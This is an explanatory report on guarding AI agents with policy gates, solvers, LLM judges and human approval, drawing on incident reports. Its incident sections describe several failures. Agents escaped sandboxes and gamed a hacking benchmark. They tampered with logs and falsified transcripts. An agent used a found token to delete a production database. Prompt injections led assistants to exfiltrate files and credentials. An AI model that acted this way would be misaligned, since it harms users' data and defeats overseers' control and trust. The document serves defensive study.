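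Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic proves an agent has no way to break a specified rule. That can be true of a rule that software checks on every call, but it doesn't mean that the agent will do its work correctly. Garman introduced the product, Greenlight, with the example of a 0.1 percent error rate per step over 1,000 steps. At that rate, a run has about a 37 percent chance of finishing without errors, and Greenlight can't raise that chance to 100 percent. It refuses calls that break a rule, but it lets through errors that break no rule, such as a booking for the wrong day.

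Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that AWS also says its proofs make repeated testing unnecessary. A proof can replace tests of whether the rules hold, but a company still needs to test whether the rules mean what it intended, as the faulty airline baggage gate showed. Greenlight itself includes such a test, a preview of which recorded calls a new rule would block.

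AWS is more careful in its technical pages. It writes on its security blog that the gateway's rules apply to tool traffic routed through the gateway, so an agent with another route to the same data would escape them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) warns that the results of a related product, which checks a model's answers against a policy, depend on how well the customer has defined that policy. Greenlight has the same weakness. Mzekandaba reports that it infers unwritten rules from agents' earlier behaviour, which could make the weakness worse. If that behaviour includes an unnoticed mistake, the draft rules may include the mistake as a rule, and the staff who approve the draft have to catch it.

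Companies including Delta Air Lines, Salesforce and the mortgage technology firm LoanLogics plan to use Greenlight or build it into their products. Neither Pogorelec nor Mzekandaba reports any customer results, such as how many tasks agents finished or how many legitimate calls the service blocked.

### Comparing permissions with a solver

An agent that works for hours often needs access that nobody foresaw. NVIDIA (2026) notes that such agents may build new tools and ask for more privileges as they work. Someone then has to decide whether each request is acceptable, and a long policy is hard to judge just by reading it.

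NVIDIA's OpenShell, a free system for running agents, includes a validator called the policy prover. A company first sets a ceiling on what any agent may ever do. When someone proposes new permissions, the prover checks whether they allow any action that the ceiling forbids. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, calls this a containment query and traces the method to earlier work at AWS on proving properties of cloud permissions.

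Take a ceiling and a proposal that each consist of one network rule. A request has a destination h and a method m, which can be GET (read data), POST (send data) or DELETE. The ceiling lets agents read from any of the company's own servers:

O(h, m) = (h ends in ".example.com") ∧ (m = GET).

An agent that is testing software asks for access to one server:

N(h, m) = (h = "build.example.com") ∧ (m ≠ DELETE).

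The proposal looks stricter, because it names a single server and rules out deletion. To check it, the solver looks for a request that satisfies

N(h, m) ∧ ¬O(h, m).

The request must go to build.example.com, which the ceiling allows, so only its method can break the ceiling. The ceiling permits GET and the proposal doesn't permit DELETE, which leaves POST. The solver returns "POST to build.example.com" as a counterexample, and a reviewer can see at once that the proposal would let the agent send data as well as read it.

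If the agent's owner changes the second condition to m = GET, the formula requires the method to be both GET and not GET. No request can satisfy it, which proves that the new proposal stays within the ceiling.

Real policies contain many rules, so the solver has to check their combined effect. With two permissions N₁ and N₂, it looks for a solution to (N₁ ∨ N₂) ∧ ¬O. According to the product page for NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the prover also counts access that connected services add. This matters because a policy's own rules can stay within the ceiling while a service's default settings take the agent beyond it.

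### Why the language matters

NVIDIA is adopting Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable comparison as one reason, along with Cedar's status as an open standard. Decidable comparison means that an algorithm can always determine whether one policy ever allows something that another forbids. Rice's theorem rules this out for policies written in a general programming language.

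Cedar has no loops, recursion or user-defined functions, and a schema fixes the type of every field. A program can therefore translate any valid policy into a finite formula for an SMT solver. *SymCert*, a paper from Amazon, presents software that does this and turns each solution back into a concrete Cedar request. The software also adds conditions that exclude impossible inputs, such as a group structure that contradicts itself. Developers can use it to prove in Lean that a policy comparison is sound and complete, meaning that it never approves a proposal that exceeds the ceiling and that every counterexample is a real request that Cedar would allow.

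Because of the restrictions, a Cedar policy can't add up the prices in an order that can have any number of items or count the refunds already paid, so other software must supply those totals. Raman lists temporal policies, which would cover the sequence of events, among OpenShell's planned work.

Google offers a similar tool for its own policy language, CEL. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that an AI agent asked to write a policy may fit it to the existing tests, and the policy may then fail on other inputs. Unlike the tests, a proof also covers those inputs.

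A comparison can only use details included in the rules. In the example, the formulas mention a destination and a method but not the account that receives the data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security report where a similar omission mattered. Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with a user's files, runs inside an isolated virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a file led the assistant to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The gate checked the destination and allowed the upload. Anthropic changed the gate to check that each request belongs to the user's own session.

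A solver comparing two lists of addresses would have detected no problem. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there, and this principle is a useful test for any rule about destinations.

### A judge for rules in plain language

Many company rules don't fit a language like Cedar because they depend on what a text means. Google's semantic governance policies, released as a preview in November 2026, use an LLM judge for such rules. The judge compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules that the company's staff write in ordinary language (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). If the call fails either comparison, it does not run and the agent receives a denial message.

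Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The company's one rule is that quarterly results may go only to its own addresses until they are officially announced. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In a third case, hidden text in a planning document instructs the agent to delete a folder of drafts. The rule doesn't cover deletion, but the judge blocks the call because the user never asked for it.

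A formal gate could enforce part of the finance rule, since a program can easily check whether an address belongs to the company, but it can't reliably recognise paraphrased unreleased results. A company that relied on the formal gate alone would have to forbid all outside email from this agent or accept that some results might leak. The judge can tell whether an outside email reveals unreleased results, though not with certainty.

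Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat writes that the judge's verdicts may vary, and recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before letting them block anything. The company also has to include the facts the judge needs, such as the announcement date, in the agent's instructions. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece.

Checking a plan against the user's request also fails when the request itself contains the harmful instruction. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt with a hidden instruction to send credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic notes that a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the instruction comes from the user. A rule that blocks unapproved destinations would still apply, because it doesn't depend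 on who gave the instruction.

Google's announcement gives no error rates, but Anthropic has measured a similar judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, a language model reviews risky actions in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports three tests of the original version:

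| Test set | Cases | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The second row is the most relevant to accidents, but it rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. LeanGuard addresses this problem with a separate confirmation screen for approving one exact action.

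### How carefully people approve actions

Without an automatic gate, many agents ask the user before each risky action. In an early count, Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests probably concerned harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic commissioned an experiment to find out whether people notice dangerous commands.

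A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic's published counts give the following breakdown:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
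|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89 percent. Having the testers review the commands auto mode allowed would have caught only six more dangerous commands. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

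This is the strongest available evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, although it comes from a company that sells the alternative. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not harm their own projects, so they may have been less attentive than developers at work. The result also doesn't show how well a person reviews a few important decisions with time to think. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

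Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. They rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Some users may have rejected a plan because they preferred a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. It does suggest that people exercise more judgement when they can see what a series of actions is meant to do.

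Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A language model also graded the harm.

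Another option is to ask users for permission less often. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that allows changes inside the project folder and blocks network access by default, permission requests fell by 84 percent. The sandbox enforced its limits whatever users approved.

### A deleted production database

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings, payments and vehicles for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

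The agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, and nobody at PocketOS had realised the token allowed this. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's interface required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The OECD's incident record (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the company eventually recovered the data, and warns that part of the account comes from the agent's own explanation.

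The token's permissions were too broad, and the agent could take an irreversible action without any check. A validator could have helped, because deleting a volume is a fixed operation and a rule against deleting production data without approval is easy to write. The validator would also have needed an accurate description of the deletion's effects, including the loss of the backups.

A gate's position would have mattered as much as its rules. The agent found the token itself and sent the request straight to the cloud provider, so a gate that covered only the agent's declared tools might have received only a general command to check. A gate at the provider, or one that controlled all network traffic, would have received the deletion request itself. OpenShell controls all network traffic and also keeps real credentials outside the sandbox, adding them to a request only after it passes the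 check.

Verifying the plan in advance would probably not have prevented the deletion, since the agent seems to have improvised it after an unexpected error, so the original plan would have passed without including it. CaMeL would have prevented the deletion if its program had no such step, and Soteria's monitor could have blocked the call at run time. The simplest remedy, a token without permission to delete volumes, would have been enough without any validator.

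### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

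Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents, meant to work in separate sandboxes, communicated through an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole ExploitGym test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs. A Spanish-language summary, UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, gives METR's figures of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents were apparently trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

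Complete mediation failed here. The sandboxes should have isolated the agents from one another and from outside systems, but the agents found routes the sandboxes did not block.

A plan validator like the one Soteria uses would not have applied, because the test required agents to write and run their own attack programs, and no checker can decide in general what such programs will do. A judge could not have relied on a rule against hacking either, because hacking was the assigned task. A short list of permitted connections, enforced outside the sandboxes, could have applied. Whether an agent may contact a given machine is a precise question whose answer doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. But the list would have protected Hugging Face only if it had covered every route out of the test.

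The incident also matters for validators that use a history of earlier actions. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. If an agent can write to the record a validator reads, it can invent the approval or identity check that a rule requires. The gate therefore has to record actions itself and store the record where the agent can't change it. Anderson's 1972 requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof has to apply to its logs too.

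### Actions that never reach the gate

Less dramatic failures have the same cause. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of weaknesses that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the clearest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project. A malicious project could include settings that ran a command immediately, so the question came too late even though it worked correctly. Claude Code now reads these settings only after the user has answered.

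Users also remove gates. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. Among active command-line users, 5 percent had a standing rule allowing any shell command, and another 43 percent had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. Anthropic found that the share of users with standing rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

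A gate's error rate on the actions it checks is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects a user who has turned it off for most actions. If a gate stops 99 percent of the dangerous actions it checks but checks only half of them, it stops 49.5 percent of all dangerous actions. Auto mode partly addresses this by ignoring the broadest standing rules, so the commands they cover go to the judge. Software outside the agent can cover more actions. NVIDIA uses controls in the operating system's kernel that still apply when an agent runs code it has written or starts other programs.

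### What incident reports can establish

A single incident report can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. After the PocketOS deletion, designers can't assume that an agent won't use a powerful token unless told to.

The reports can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many agents held similar tokens and did no harm. Incidents become public mainly when they cause damage, the victim decides to speak, or the story is unusual. When a gate prevents damage, the case usually stays private. Anthropic has published three such cases from its own offices, including one in which auto mode blocked an attempt to shut down processes in about 2,000 containers, the isolated units in which its jobs run. But a company chooses which successes to publish, so these three don't reveal how many dangerous actions the gate missed.

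Claims about what a gate would have prevented are also less certain than claims about what happened. A blocked agent may stop, ask for help or look for another route, and the Hugging Face agents kept looking for days. The PocketOS agent might have accepted a refusal or found a different token.

Investigators could answer some of these questions with better access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs complete transcripts or access to the environments, interviews with staff, the ability to search the training data, and permission to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. Investigators could use repeated runs to estimate how often an agent makes the same choice. They could also repeat the runs with a gate in place to measure how often it stops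 the damage and what the agents do after a refusal.
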